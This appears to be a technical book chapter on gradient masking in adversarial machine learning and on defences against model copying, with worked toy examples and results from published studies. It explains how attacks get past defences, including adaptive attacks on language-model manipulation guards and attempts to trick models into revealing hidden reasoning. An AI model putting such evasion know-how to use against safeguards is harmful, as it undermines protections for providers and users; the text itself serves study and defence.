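At a temperature of 100, a network's logits must be 100 times as large to produce the same probabilities as at a temperature of 1. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains that training therefore increases the logits in proportion to the temperature. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 before deploying the second network, but the logits remain large, so nearly all the probability goes to one option.

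Defensive distillation appeared to work very well. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on one network and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on another, while changing accuracy by less than 1.37 percentage points. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), tested the defence against the fast gradient sign method on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The attack's success rate fell from 88.03 per cent without the defence to less than 1.5 per cent at a distillation temperature of 100.

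Carlini and Wagner broke the defence the same year, reporting a 100 per cent success rate against distilled networks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They also repeated an older attack at several temperatures and found, as the defence's designers had, that it failed more often as the temperature rose. With their own attack, however, the average change needed to fool the network had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Images that fooled the network were still as close to the originals as before, but the older attack could no longer find them.

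### A masked classifier with one input

Suppose, for example, that a classifier takes a single number x between 0 and 1, computes the logit 4x − 2, and answers "yes" when the logit is positive, so the decision boundary is at x = 0.5. The probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^−(4x−2)), and its gradient is 4p(1 − p). At x = 0.9 the logit is 1.6, the probability is 0.83 and the gradient is 0.56. Because the gradient is positive, an attacker who wants a "no" can tell that x must decrease.

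Training at a temperature of 100 would multiply the logit by roughly 100. The new logit, 400x − 200, is positive for exactly the same inputs, so every label stays the same. But at x = 0.9 the logit is 160, and the gradient of the probability is about 10⁻⁶⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the gradient as zero. The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's sign, so it would still have worked if the computer had kept the 10⁻⁶⁷. Zero has no sign, so the attack stays at 0.9. PGD also stays there, because it calculates the same zero at every step.

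A white-box attacker can solve this problem by using the gradient of the logit instead of the probability. The logit's gradient is 400 everywhere, a hundred times as large as before the masking.

Ordinary training can produce the same failure. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers, with no added defence, to decide whether a voter had marked a bubble on a ballot paper. Several models became so confident that their gradients disappeared. For one marked example, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the computer rounded the two probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient calculation starts from the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, which was now zero.

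Against a ResNet-20 trained on clearly blank or filled bubbles, a standard attack failed on every test image even when it could change every pixel to any value. This could not be a true measure of the model's robustness, because an attacker could have replaced a blank bubble with a filled one. Mahmood and colleagues then based the attack on the difference between the logits, and the model's accuracy under the same conditions fell from 100 per cent to zero. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, the improved attack still failed on every image. The model therefore did resist small changes, but not the much larger ones that the standard attack's failure had suggested it could withstand.

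### Attacks that need no gradient from the target

A customer who attacks a model through queries never receives its gradients, so masking them does not directly hinder the attack. The attacker has three main options, and the masked classifier resists only one version of one of them.

The attacker can estimate a gradient by comparing the scores of nearby inputs. If the masked classifier returns logits, two queries are enough. The logit is 160 at x = 0.9 and 156 at x = 0.89, so the slope is 400 and the boundary lies 160/400 = 0.4 below 0.9, at x = 0.5. If the classifier instead returns probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic, both scores are exactly 1, so the estimated slope is zero and this version of the attack fails. The same happens for any pair of inputs above about 0.54.

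Estimating a single gradient for an image made up of 3,072 numbers would take 6,144 queries if an attacker measured the slope separately for each number, with one query on either side of its value. Attackers reduce the number of queries by changing many pixels at once and reusing what they have learned. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

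An attacker who receives only labels can search for the boundary instead, using the same halving search that worked on the mole classifier. The masked classifier returns "no" at 0.1 and "yes" at 0.9, and after 20 queries the interval has shrunk to 0.8/2²⁰, less than a millionth. The first midpoint is the boundary itself, but the attacker can't tell this from a single label and must continue. The search takes 20 queries with or without masking because masking doesn't change the labels.

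For an image, the attacker can start from a picture that already has the wrong label and repeatedly halve its distance from the original until they reach the boundary where the label changes. They then move along the boundary towards the original, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. Vassilev and colleagues trace this approach to the Boundary Attack, which tried random steps, and describe a later method, HopSkipJumpAttack, that uses fewer queries by estimating a better direction.

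The third option is to train a substitute and use its gradients. Suppose the attacker collects the masked classifier's labels at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 and fits a simple formula to them. The points are symmetrical about 0.5, so the substitute's boundary is also there. The substitute's gradient stays usable as long as the attacker stops training before its logits become extreme. Following that gradient down from 0.9 leads to inputs below 0.5, which the masked classifier also labels "no".

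| Method, starting from x = 0.9 | Logit 4x − 2 | Logit 400x − 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the probability | 0.56 | Stored as zero |
| Gradient of the logit | 4 | 400 |
| Differences between probabilities | Work | Fail |
| Differences between logits | 2 queries | 2 queries |
| Halving by labels | 20 queries | 20 queries |
| Substitute trained on labels | Works | Works |

### Fooling commercial services with labels alone

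Papernot and colleagues demonstrated the substitute attack on real services. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for customers. MetaMind's system spent 36 hours training a model and reported an accuracy of 94.97 per cent. The researchers never saw the model's design or weights, and attacked it using only the labels it returned.

The attackers began with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and trained a substitute on MetaMind's labels for them. They then altered each image in the direction in which the substitute's answer changed fastest, asked MetaMind to label the new images, and trained the substitute again. Six rounds produced a training set of 6,400 images. The final substitute correctly classified only 67 per cent of the standard test images, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72 per cent of the adversarial examples built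 with it. When the attackers started from 150 images in the standard collection instead, the two figures rose to 81.20 and 84.24 per cent. An inaccurate substitute can therefore still be good enough for making adversarial examples that fool the original model.

The researchers repeated the attack on models trained by Amazon and Google, sending each model 800 queries. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19 per cent of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94 per cent. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same two results and finds that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model, including decision trees, which have no gradients to mask. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about ten times the usual limit for colour photographs, although people could still read the digits.

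Papernot and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, which Papernot had helped to invent. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to the distilled network, but it succeeded at every distillation temperature they tried when they applied it to a substitute and transferred the results. They suggested that distillation flattens the gradients near the training images, while ordinary training of the substitute does not.

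Another experiment by Papernot and colleagues shows how masking differs from real resistance. They used adversarial training, in which a developer adds adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data. They trained one model on changes of up to 0.15 and another on changes of up to 0.3, then attacked both with changes of 0.3. Direct attacks on the first model succeeded 10.12 per cent of the time, but attacks transferred from a substitute model succeeded 38.54 per cent of the time, so the first model was making many mistakes that an attacker could not find from its gradients. For the second model the figures were 0.91 and 1.31 per cent, so it had learned to avoid most of these mistakes, at least against this one-step attack.

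### The defences of 2018

By 2018 researchers routinely tested defences with many-step attacks such as PGD, and some new defences appeared to survive them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed resistance to white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on making gradients useless to attackers, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

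"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used a different method for each cause of gradient masking. For shattered gradients, the attack ran the defended model as usual but replaced the step that broke the gradient with a similar smooth one when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but still led to adversarial examples. A thermometer-encoded model had kept 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under its designers' own attack, and the new attack reduced this to zero. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had appeared to raise robust accuracy to 80 per cent. Under the new attack it was 30 per cent, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding, because the model had trained against a weaker attack.

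Athalye and colleagues attacked defences with random gradients by averaging the gradients over many runs. One such defence resized and padded images at random, and its designers had said that attacking so many possible patterns at once was "computationally impossible". The averaging attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

When gradients vanish or explode over a long calculation, an attacker can rewrite the problem to avoid that calculation, or replace it with a simpler one when computing the gradient. The second approach reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which used a generative model to clean images, from a claimed 46 per cent to 9 per cent. It was less effective against Defense-GAN, which worked in a similar way. The attack succeeded on only 45 per cent of images, partly because Defense-GAN's cleaning step was imperfect.

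The two defences that did not mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either defence, but robust accuracy was modest, at 47 per cent for one and 15 per cent for the other, which was tested under a tighter limit on changes to the input.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masking. Each one shows that an attack has missed mistakes it should have been able to find:

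- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack. The longer attack can do everything the shorter one can, so it must be getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. Someone who has the weights can also run every black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse is misusing its extra information.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs. It could have replaced the whole image with one from another class.
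- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. A useful gradient should do better than chance.
- A larger limit does not increase the success rate. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one.

The masked classifier shows four of these signs. Starting from x = 0.9, a gradient attack fails whatever the limit on how far it can move x, and even with no limit, while a label-only attack succeeds. If the attacker can move x by up to 0.5, about one in six random points between 0.4 and 1 gets the label "no". The classifier doesn't show the first sign, because one-step and many-step gradient attacks both fail.

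The ballot classifiers also showed signs of gradient masking. The standard attack reduced one network's accuracy to zero when pixel changes were limited to 64/255, but accuracy rose to 45.3 per cent when there was no limit.

A model can pass all five tests and still have masked gradients. The tests compare attacks with one another, or with the success an attack must achieve when it can change the input without limit. If all the attacks are too weak, iterative attacks may still beat one-step attacks and larger limits may still make attacks more successful, even though every accuracy measured under attack is much too high. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case.

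Some researchers nevertheless use the list to certify that a defence doesn't mask gradients. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its defence shows none of the five signs. This removes five reasons to suspect masking, but it doesn't show that a better attack would fail. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector has no masked gradients because white-box attacks worked and attacks transferred from other models did not. Transferred attacks can also fail because the other models are too different from the target, so their failure is weak evidence about the target's gradients. The paper leaves query-based attacks and a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

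Other tests examine the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025) measured the size of its defended model's gradients and compared them with the changes in error that followed small movements of the input. Both checks are necessary. At x = 0.9, the masked classifier's computed gradient is zero and small movements produce no measurable change in error, so the two agree and only the gradient's size reveals the problem. Even a gradient that passes both checks can lead an attack to a nearby point where it stops making progress.

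*Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The researchers replaced the defence's gradient with random noise, and the attack performed about as well as before. The original gradient had evidently given the attacker little or no useful information, so the defence's apparent robustness came from masking.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Stronger evidence comes from an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues say that anyone who proposes a defence must attempt one. Recent evaluations show how much difference adaptive attacks make.

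Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They had also shown that altering a blank image to make the model classify it as "cat" produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful and that attacks worked when there was no limit on how much the image could change.

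Zhang and colleagues found masking with two existing tests. They plotted the model's error for small changes to an image and saw sharp spikes, which would trap an attack that follows the gradient. They also retrained the model's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack should have found one every time but did so in only 60 per cent of cases.

Their own attack combined known techniques. They built adversarial examples on a version of the model that took a simple average of the layers' predictions, averaging gradients over many random runs, and then transferred the examples to the full model.

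| Attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from the simplified model | 32.6% |
| Averaging over random runs | 27.5% |
| More steps and a different measure of error | 11.3% |

Each of the last three rows extends the attack in the row above. Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each image reduced accuracy to 10.9 per cent. AutoAttack is a demanding test for many models, but its procedure is fixed, so it could not adapt to how this defence combined its predictions.

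Attacks need checking as well. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found that a bug in an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' study allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang's team now recommends saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program that uses no information about the attack.

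The same problem affects other kinds of defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 defences against attempts to manipulate language models with harmful or deceptive text. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested a language-model guard and found that adapting the attack raised its success rate from near zero to roughly one in three. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore gives the attacker knowledge of the defence in every result it reports, and identifies the one defence it did not have the budget to attack adaptively.

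Privacy defences can give the same false reassurance. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studied membership inference from a language model's token vocabulary. Removing some revealing tokens reduced a fixed attack's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but two attacks adapted to the defence scored 0.653 and 0.694. None of the defences tested reduced adaptive attacks to the level of guessing.

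### What masking is worth

Masking can still increase the number of queries an attack needs. An attacker who could find the one-input classifier's boundary from two logits needs about 20 queries if the answers contain only labels. Random answers increase the number further, because reducing the noise in an estimate by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many queries. If the provider charges for queries and watches for unusual patterns, the extra queries may discourage an attacker or give the provider time to respond.

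*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) aims for this kind of benefit by trapping attacks that search by comparing scores. Its designers also tested it against an attacker who sometimes accepts a worse result to escape the traps. The defence performed worst in this test, but they report that it still matched the best previous method. However, they chose the adaptation themselves, and another attacker might find a better one. A defence against score-based attacks also offers no assurance against attackers who use only labels.

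Athalye and colleagues reject extra computing time as a measure of robustness, so they consider a model that takes ten seconds to attack no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise distinguish a few days of computing on ordinary hardware from the difficulty of breaking a cipher. This argument is convincing when the attacker has the weights and can work undisturbed. But the provider of a live service can count queries and cut off the customer. Even so, masking does not make it harder to train a substitute model on the labels the service returns, and an attacker with a substitute can create any number of adversarial examples without further queries. Attackers can also divide their queries among several accounts, as Papernot and colleagues pointed out.

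### Resisting bad inputs and resisting copying

A defence can make a model hard to fool (robustness) without keeping it secret (confidentiality), or the reverse, though people often credit masking with both. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues class attacks that fool a model as violations of integrity and model extraction as a compromise of privacy.

Every input that fooled the classifier before masking still fools it, and an attacker can use 20 labels to build a copy that answers "yes" above 0.5 and agrees with the original almost everywhere. Masking does hide the exact formula, 4x − 2, which the attacker could otherwise work out from the probabilities at 0.1 and 0.9. After masking, the computer rounds the probability at 0.9 to 1, so the attacker learns little more than the label. A provider could hide the same information by returning only labels, without changing the model.

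Real robustness does not prevent copying either. An adversarially trained model may classify altered images correctly, but a rival can still collect its answers and train a substitute on them. More reliable answers may even make better training data. An attacker can also fool a model without building a substitute, by querying it repeatedly and using the labels it returns to follow its decision boundary.

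## Gradient-based protections against copying

Gradients can help someone copy a model as well as fool it. The target model's gradients with respect to its inputs reveal its weights, so a provider can slow copying by keeping those gradients secret. The provider can also alter the answers that the copier uses to train a substitute model. The substitute's gradients during training depend on these answers, so altering them can make the training go wrong.

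### What a gradient gives away

Few services return gradients under that name, but some explain their answers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that mattered most, and the simplest kind is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. A doctor who asked why the mole classifier preferred "refer" to "check again" might receive the gradient (0.4, 0.3), meaning that a millimetre of diameter counted slightly more than a point of raggedness. These numbers are also the exact differences between the two options' weights.

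*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows how much faster an attacker can copy a model that returns gradients. Copying the formula 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 takes three queries that return only the score. Its gradient is (3, −2) at every input, so one query that returns both the score and the gradient reveals the whole formula. For a linear formula with *d* inputs, an attacker needs one such query instead of *d* + 1 ordinary ones.

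Gradients also reduce the number of measurements needed to copy ReLU networks with one hidden layer. When a neuron switches on or off, the gradient changes by that neuron's contribution. In the network 4 · max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + 7, the gradient is (0, 0) on one side of the bend and (12, −8) on the other. Subtracting one from the other gives the neuron's weights, up to a scale factor and sign. An attacker who sees only scores needs several measurements at the bend to find them.

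Milli and colleagues' algorithm draws a random line through the input space and finds each bend in the network's output along that line by repeated halving. It subtracts the gradients on either side of each bend, then solves a set of linear equations for the missing signs. For *h* hidden neurons, it needs on the order of *h* log *h* queries, regardless of the number of inputs, *d*. An attacker who receives only scores needs at least on the order of *dh* queries. The proof requires exact gradients and hidden neurons whose weights are linearly independent, meaning that no neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the others'.

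The gap comes from the amount of information in each answer. A network of this kind with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small digit image, and 100 hidden neurons has 78,500 weights. A score is one number, so the attacker needs tens of thousands of scores. A gradient and a score together are 785 numbers, so 100 answers contain as many numbers as the network has weights.

Milli and colleagues also trained substitutes to match a target's gradients as well as its scores. On handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the same design took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 ordinary ones. For two larger networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries by only about a factor of ten. Smoothing the explanations with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at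 many points around an input, made practically no difference to the number of queries needed.

Withholding gradients forces an attacker to make more queries but does not prevent this attack, because the attacker can estimate gradients from scores. Milli and colleagues show that their algorithm then needs on the order of *dh* log *h* ordinary queries, roughly *d* times as many as it needs with gradients. That factor is 2 for the mole classifier and 3,072 for a small colour photograph.

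### Explanations that are not gradients

Other explanations can reveal as much. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different answer. For the mole 8 millimetres wide with a border score of 4, the nearest point where the answer changes from "refer" to "check again" has a width of 7.36 millimetres and a border score of 3.52. The step from the mole to that point is (−0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the boundary, so one exact counterfactual is enough to draw the whole line 4*d* + 3*b* = 40. Finding the same line from labels took two searches of about twenty queries each.

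Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday's *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on extraction. In one study, counterfactuals let a substitute model agree with its target about 93 per cent of the time after 1,000 queries on census data. In another, gradient explanations cut the queries needed for an 81 per cent accurate copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 20 million to 2.5 million. Explanations that scored individual pixels were too uninformative to guide an attack on image classifiers. Oksuz et al. conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, because the danger depends on whether the explanation preserves the information an attack needs.

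The review also sorts attacks by how the explanation reaches the attacker:

- The service returns it with the answer.
- The attacker derives it from ordinary predictions, for example with a substitute model.
- It comes from a report written for another person, which somebody has shared, leaked or stolen.
- The attacker has privileged access to the model or its training.
- The developer has published a simplified model that explains the original as a whole.

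Turning off explanations blocks only the first of these routes. In one reviewed study, attackers who derived their own explanations kept part of the advantage.

A provider might instead keep the explanations and distort them slightly. One study in the review tested this against an attack that trains a substitute on both predictions and explanations. The distortion changed the attack's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because the attack could still learn from the predictions, which the defence did not alter. A distorted explanation can also look different to a person and remain just as useful for training. In another study, counterfactuals generated with differential privacy worked better, reducing copying towards the level achieved without explanations.

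### How an altered answer misdirects training

The second measure targets the copier's own training. Suppose a service returns a probability *y*ᵢ for each option *i*, and the substitute gives that option the probability *f*ᵢ. The copier usually reduces the error −Σ *y*ᵢ log *f*ᵢ, so each training step moves the substitute's weights in the direction

Σ *y*ᵢ *g*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of log *f*ᵢ with respect to those weights. The copier's network determines the *g*ᵢ, but the provider chooses the *y*ᵢ and so has partial control over the direction of every step.

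The mole classifier's true answer for the example mole is 1, 40 and 59 per cent. A substitute that already predicts these numbers should stay as it is. If the provider returns 11, 40 and 49 per cent instead, training on that answer raises the substitute's probability for "harmless" and lowers its probability for "refer". The most probable option is still "refer", so a customer who reads only the label notices nothing. But a doctor who relies on the probabilities sees an 11 per cent chance that the mole is harmless, when the model computed 1 per cent.

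The usual limit on such changes is a limit on the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the probabilities. In this example it is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The largest possible distance is 2, when all the probability moves to other options.

### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, proposed choosing the altered answer so that the copier's step points as far as possible from its true direction. If *u* is the step that the true answer would produce and *v* the step from the altered one, the defence maximises the angle between them, or equivalently 1 − cos(*u*, *v*). *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes the result as a weighted average,

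*y*′ = (1 − α)*y* + αη,

where η is the set of probabilities that would do the most damage and α sets how much of it to mix in. For the example mole, suppose η puts all the probability on "harmless". With α = 0.1 the answer becomes 11, 36 and 53 per cent, and the label survives. With α = 0.4 it becomes about 41, 24 and 35 per cent, so the service calls a suspicious mole harmless. A larger α gives more protection at the expense of honest customers.

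The provider has never seen the copier's network, so it calculates these angles using a stand-in network with random starting weights. It must also calculate a separate gradient for every option the model can choose, which is practical with ten options but very slow with the tens of thousands of tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

Orekondy and colleagues reported that the method raised the error rates of copied models by a factor of up to 85, had minimal impact on honest users, and withstood tens of thousands of queries. An error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so an 85-fold increase is possible only where a copy made without the defence was wrong less than 1.2 per cent of the time. The figure therefore comes from an easy task and is a poor guide to harder ones.

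### Gradient redirection

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, replaced the angle with a target direction *z* that the provider chooses. Among all valid sets of probabilities within an L1 distance ε of the true answer, their method finds the one whose training step goes furthest in the direction *z*:

maximise ⟨Σ *y*′ᵢ *g*ᵢ, *z*⟩, subject to Σ|*y*′ᵢ − *y*ᵢ| ≤ ε.

Each option has a fixed value, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *z*⟩, which measures how far a unit of probability on that option pushes the copier towards *z*. The best solution moves a total probability of ε/2 from the least valuable options to the most valuable one. If "harmless" is the most valuable option for the example mole and "refer" the least, a limit of 0.2 gives the answer 11, 40 and 49 per cent. A limit of 0.4 gives 21, 40 and 39 per cent, which changes the label to "check again".

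The researchers proved that this simple procedure is optimal. They also found a way to calculate all the values together, using about as much computation as running the stand-in three more times, so the computation no longer grows with the number of options.

Mazeika and colleagues strengthened the defence with two other changes. First, they used the same direction for every query, increasing all the weights together, so that the pushes added up over a training run. Earlier methods chose a new direction for each query, and the pushes could cancel out. Second, they trained the stand-in on the copier's own queries, which made it more like the real substitute, and stopped the training early because this worked better.

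They tested the result against copiers who had photographs similar to the original training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Cost" is the accuracy that honest users lose, in percentage points, and CUB200 is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 75.0 | 81.4 |
| Copy, no defence | 91.0 | 64.5 | 59.7 |
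| Copy, prediction poisoning, cost 1 | 87.4 | 57.0 | 50.4 |
| Copy, gradient redirection, cost 1 | 83.6 | 56.6 | 45.9 |
| Copy, gradient redirection, cost 5 | 76.6 | 47.0 | 39.3 |

Gradient redirection reduced the copy's accuracy by 7 to 14 points, depending on the task, while honest users lost one point. That is a favourable trade-off for the provider, but a copy with 83.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still usable.

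The results look weaker when the limit applies to the probabilities themselves. With an average L1 distance of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 copy lost only half a point of accuracy. With a distance of 0.5, which moves a quarter of the probability to other options, it lost 6.5 points. A provider whose customers need reliable probabilities can therefore get very little protection this way. The provider also cannot alter only the answers it sends to copiers, because a careful copier's queries look like anyone else's.

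### Replacing the model: MISLEADER

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changes the model instead of editing its answers. The provider trains a replacement while a simulated copier tries to imitate it. The training rewards the replacement for agreeing with the original on ordinary images and for disagreeing with the simulated copier on cropped, tilted and recoloured versions of them. The provider repeats this for three networks of different designs and returns the average of their predictions.

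Cheng and colleagues compared this with the two older methods on CIFAR-10, allowing those methods an L1 distance of 1. The copiers had no photographs of their own and sent artificial images, 20 million to copy from probabilities and 8 million to copy from labels. These are the results for one copier design, again as accuracy in per cent:

| Defence | Service for honest users | Copy from probabilities | Copy from labels |
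|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 87.4 | 84.7 |
| Prediction poisoning | 94.6 | 78.1 | 84.1 |
| Gradient redirection | 94.7 | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| MISLEADER | 95.5 | 40.7 | 71.0 |

MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of a copy trained on probabilities by nearly 47 points and slightly improved accuracy for honest users. The improvement probably comes from averaging three networks, which often raises accuracy by itself. The provider has to run all three for every answer.

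The experiment favoured the defence in some respects. The copiers used the same three network designs as the simulated copiers in the defence's training. They also sent artificial images, on which the replacement can give strange answers without honest customers noticing. Against copiers who sent real photographs, Cheng and colleagues report a smaller advantage over other defences, often a little more than five points. They leave adaptive attacks to future work.

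### Copying from the labels that remain

The main weakness of altering probabilities is that a copier can ignore them and use only the labels, most of which both prediction poisoning and gradient redirection have to leave unchanged for honest users. The last column of the table shows that, against such a copier, the two methods lowered the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is within the variation between repeated runs. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) makes the same criticism of an earlier defence that never changed the label. In *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a method of copying from labels evaded prediction poisoning better than the other attacks in the comparison.

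Mazeika and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion. Copiers who switched to labels did worse at first, because labels contain less information, but their accuracy fell less as the provider altered the answers more. The researchers counted this as a success for the defence because the copier's error was higher in most settings. Their copiers trained on fixed collections of photographs, whereas those in the MISLEADER experiment could send millions of queries, which may explain the difference. Altering probabilities seems most useful against a copier who can send only a few queries and needs to learn as much as possible from each.

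MISLEADER does better against copying from labels because the replacement model can give different labels from the original, at least on unusual inputs. Even so, the copy was right 71 per cent of the time.

Some services use an encoder to convert an image or text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which they return instead of a label. Customers use these representations to build their own models. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, considered five existing defences, including prediction poisoning, and found that none suited encoders without changes. Some of the defences need labels, and a representation of 2,048 numbers reveals much more than a few probabilities. With 200,000 queries, the researchers copied an encoder trained on 1.2 million images. A clothing classifier built on the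 copy was 90.5 per cent accurate, compared with 91.9 per cent for one built on the original.

### When the stand-in is wrong

Prediction poisoning and gradient redirection both calculate their alterations using a stand-in for the copier's model and rely on the same alterations harming the real one. Mazeika and colleagues confirmed that the harm carries over, and more so when the stand-in has trained on the copier's queries. But they assumed that the provider has all of those queries before the copier's training begins. A live service would have to keep retraining the stand-in. It would also have to identify the copier's queries, which is difficult when a campaign uses thousands of accounts.

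The network's design also affects how well copying works. When Cheng and colleagues protected a service with only one of their three networks, a copier that used the same design got the best copy. They averaged all three designs to avoid depending on one. A copier can train several substitutes of different designs on the same answers and keep the best, without making more queries.

### Restoring altered answers

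A copier can also try to undo the alteration before training. If the provider adds random noise, the copier can reduce it by averaging. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an attack by Lukas and colleagues in which the copier sends several slightly modified versions of each image and averages the answers. The true answer should be nearly the same for every version, while the alterations differ and partly cancel out.

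If the alterations follow a fixed rule, a copier can attack more directly by working out the rule and reversing it. Suppose the mole service always moves ten percentage points from the most probable option to the least probable. When the service returns 11, 40 and 49 per cent, a copier who knows the rule can move the ten points back and recover the true answer of 1, 40 and 59 per cent.

The attack in *D-DAE: Defense-Penetrating Model Extraction Attacks* automates this idea. According to *QUEEN* (2024), which tested its own defence against such attacks, the attack has three stages. The copier first uses a classifier to identify which defence the service is using. The copier then trains their own models, called shadow models, whose true answers they know, applies the identified defence to those answers, and trains another network to convert the altered answers back into the true ones. Finally,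 the copier uses that network to clean the answers from the real service.

A copier cannot always restore the original answers. Mazeika and colleagues describe a defence called reverse sigmoid, which can turn two different true answers into the same altered one, so the copier cannot tell which was correct. It preserves nearly all labels but has to change the probabilities a great deal to have much effect. Alterations calculated for a secret stand-in are also harder to reverse than those made by a simple rule. However, even a partly corrected answer is better training material than the altered one, and the copier can still use the label if restoration fails.

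*Model-Guardian* (2025) objects that these defences all affect honest queries and only lower the quality of the copy. The objection is fair if a provider needs to stop copying altogether, but one that only needs a stolen product to be clearly worse than its own may still accept these defences.

### Hiding a language model's reasoning

Many language-model services return only text, so the provider has no probabilities to alter. Mazeika and colleagues report that in 2022 OpenAI returned only 2 per cent of the available probabilities and the Israeli company AI21 only 0.03 per cent. They regard withholding probabilities as a crude defence that also deprives honest customers of useful information. It does not stop distillation from the text itself.

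The reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, called a reasoning trace, is often the most valuable text for a copier because it shows a substitute model the steps that lead to the answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed customers a summary instead of the full trace and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Hiding a trace resembles withholding a gradient, because the customer still gets the answer but learns much less from each query. It also makes it harder for an honest customer to check how the model reached its conclusion.

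In the campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, copiers tried to obtain a model's hidden reasoning by manipulating the model into revealing it or asking the model to reconstruct it. A reconstruction may differ from the original trace and still be good training material. A provider that hides traces therefore also has to detect or refuse requests to recreate them, although many students and programmers have good reasons to ask for an explanation.

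### Antidistillation sampling

In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a way to show a model's reasoning trace while hindering anyone who trains a copy on it. Their method applies gradient redirection to the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token at random according to its probabilities, and several choices are usually acceptable. The method favours those that would do the most harm to a model trained on them.

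The provider again needs a stand-in, here a smaller language model, and a set of test problems. It first calculates the direction in which to change the stand-in's weights so that its error on those problems rises, and makes a slightly worsened version by moving the weights that way. For each possible next token *t*, it then compares the two versions. A token that the worsened version finds more likely than the normal one is a token that would push a student towards the worsened weights. If Δ(*t*) is that difference in log probability, scaled by the size of the change in the weights, and *p*(*t*) is the original model's own probability, the provider chooses the next token with a probability proportional to

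*p*(*t*)^(1/τ) · e^(λΔ(*t*)),

where τ is the usual sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

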